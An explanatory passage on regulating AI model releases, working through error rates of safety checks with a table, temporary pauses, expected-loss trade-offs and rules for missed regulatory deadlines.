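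A regulator that can block releases will sometimes use that power wrongly. Suppose it checks 200 models over ten years, of which 10 are really over the limit. Its check catches nine of those 10 (90 per cent) and wrongly fails 19 of the other 190 (10 per cent).

| Rule | Models over the limit that it stops | Models over the limit that it allows | Acceptable models that it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
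| One failed check stops a model | 9 | 1 | 19 |
| Two independent checks must both fail a model | About 8 | About 2 | About 2 |

With one check that is right 90 per cent of the time, the regulator stops 28 models. About two-thirds of them are stopped wrongly, because most models are acceptable. With a second check, the regulator wrongly stops far fewer models but lets through about one more dangerous one. In practice the gain would be smaller, because the two checks would not be fully independent.

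The regulator can get much of the benefit of both rules by making the first decision temporary. One failed check would pause the release for a fixed period while a second team examines the model. A six-week pause protects the public during that examination and does limited damage to a developer whose model turns out to be acceptable.

The reasonable cost of a pause depends on the harm it could prevent. Suppose holding back a model for three months costs the public $1 billion in lost benefits. On a simple expected-loss calculation, the delay is worthwhile if it avoids a 1 in 100 chance of a $100 billion disaster, or a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion one. The regulator should make this comparison when it sets the limit.

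The law must also specify what happens if the regulator misses its deadline. Treating silence as approval would let a developer send its documents late and wait, while treating it as refusal would let officials avoid a difficult decision by doing nothing. A sensible rule would pause the review period while the developer owes information, and otherwise allow the release when the period ends. But if the developer itself estimates that a model's risk is near or above the limit, the regulator should have to make a decision and publish its reasons, whether it approves or refuses the release.
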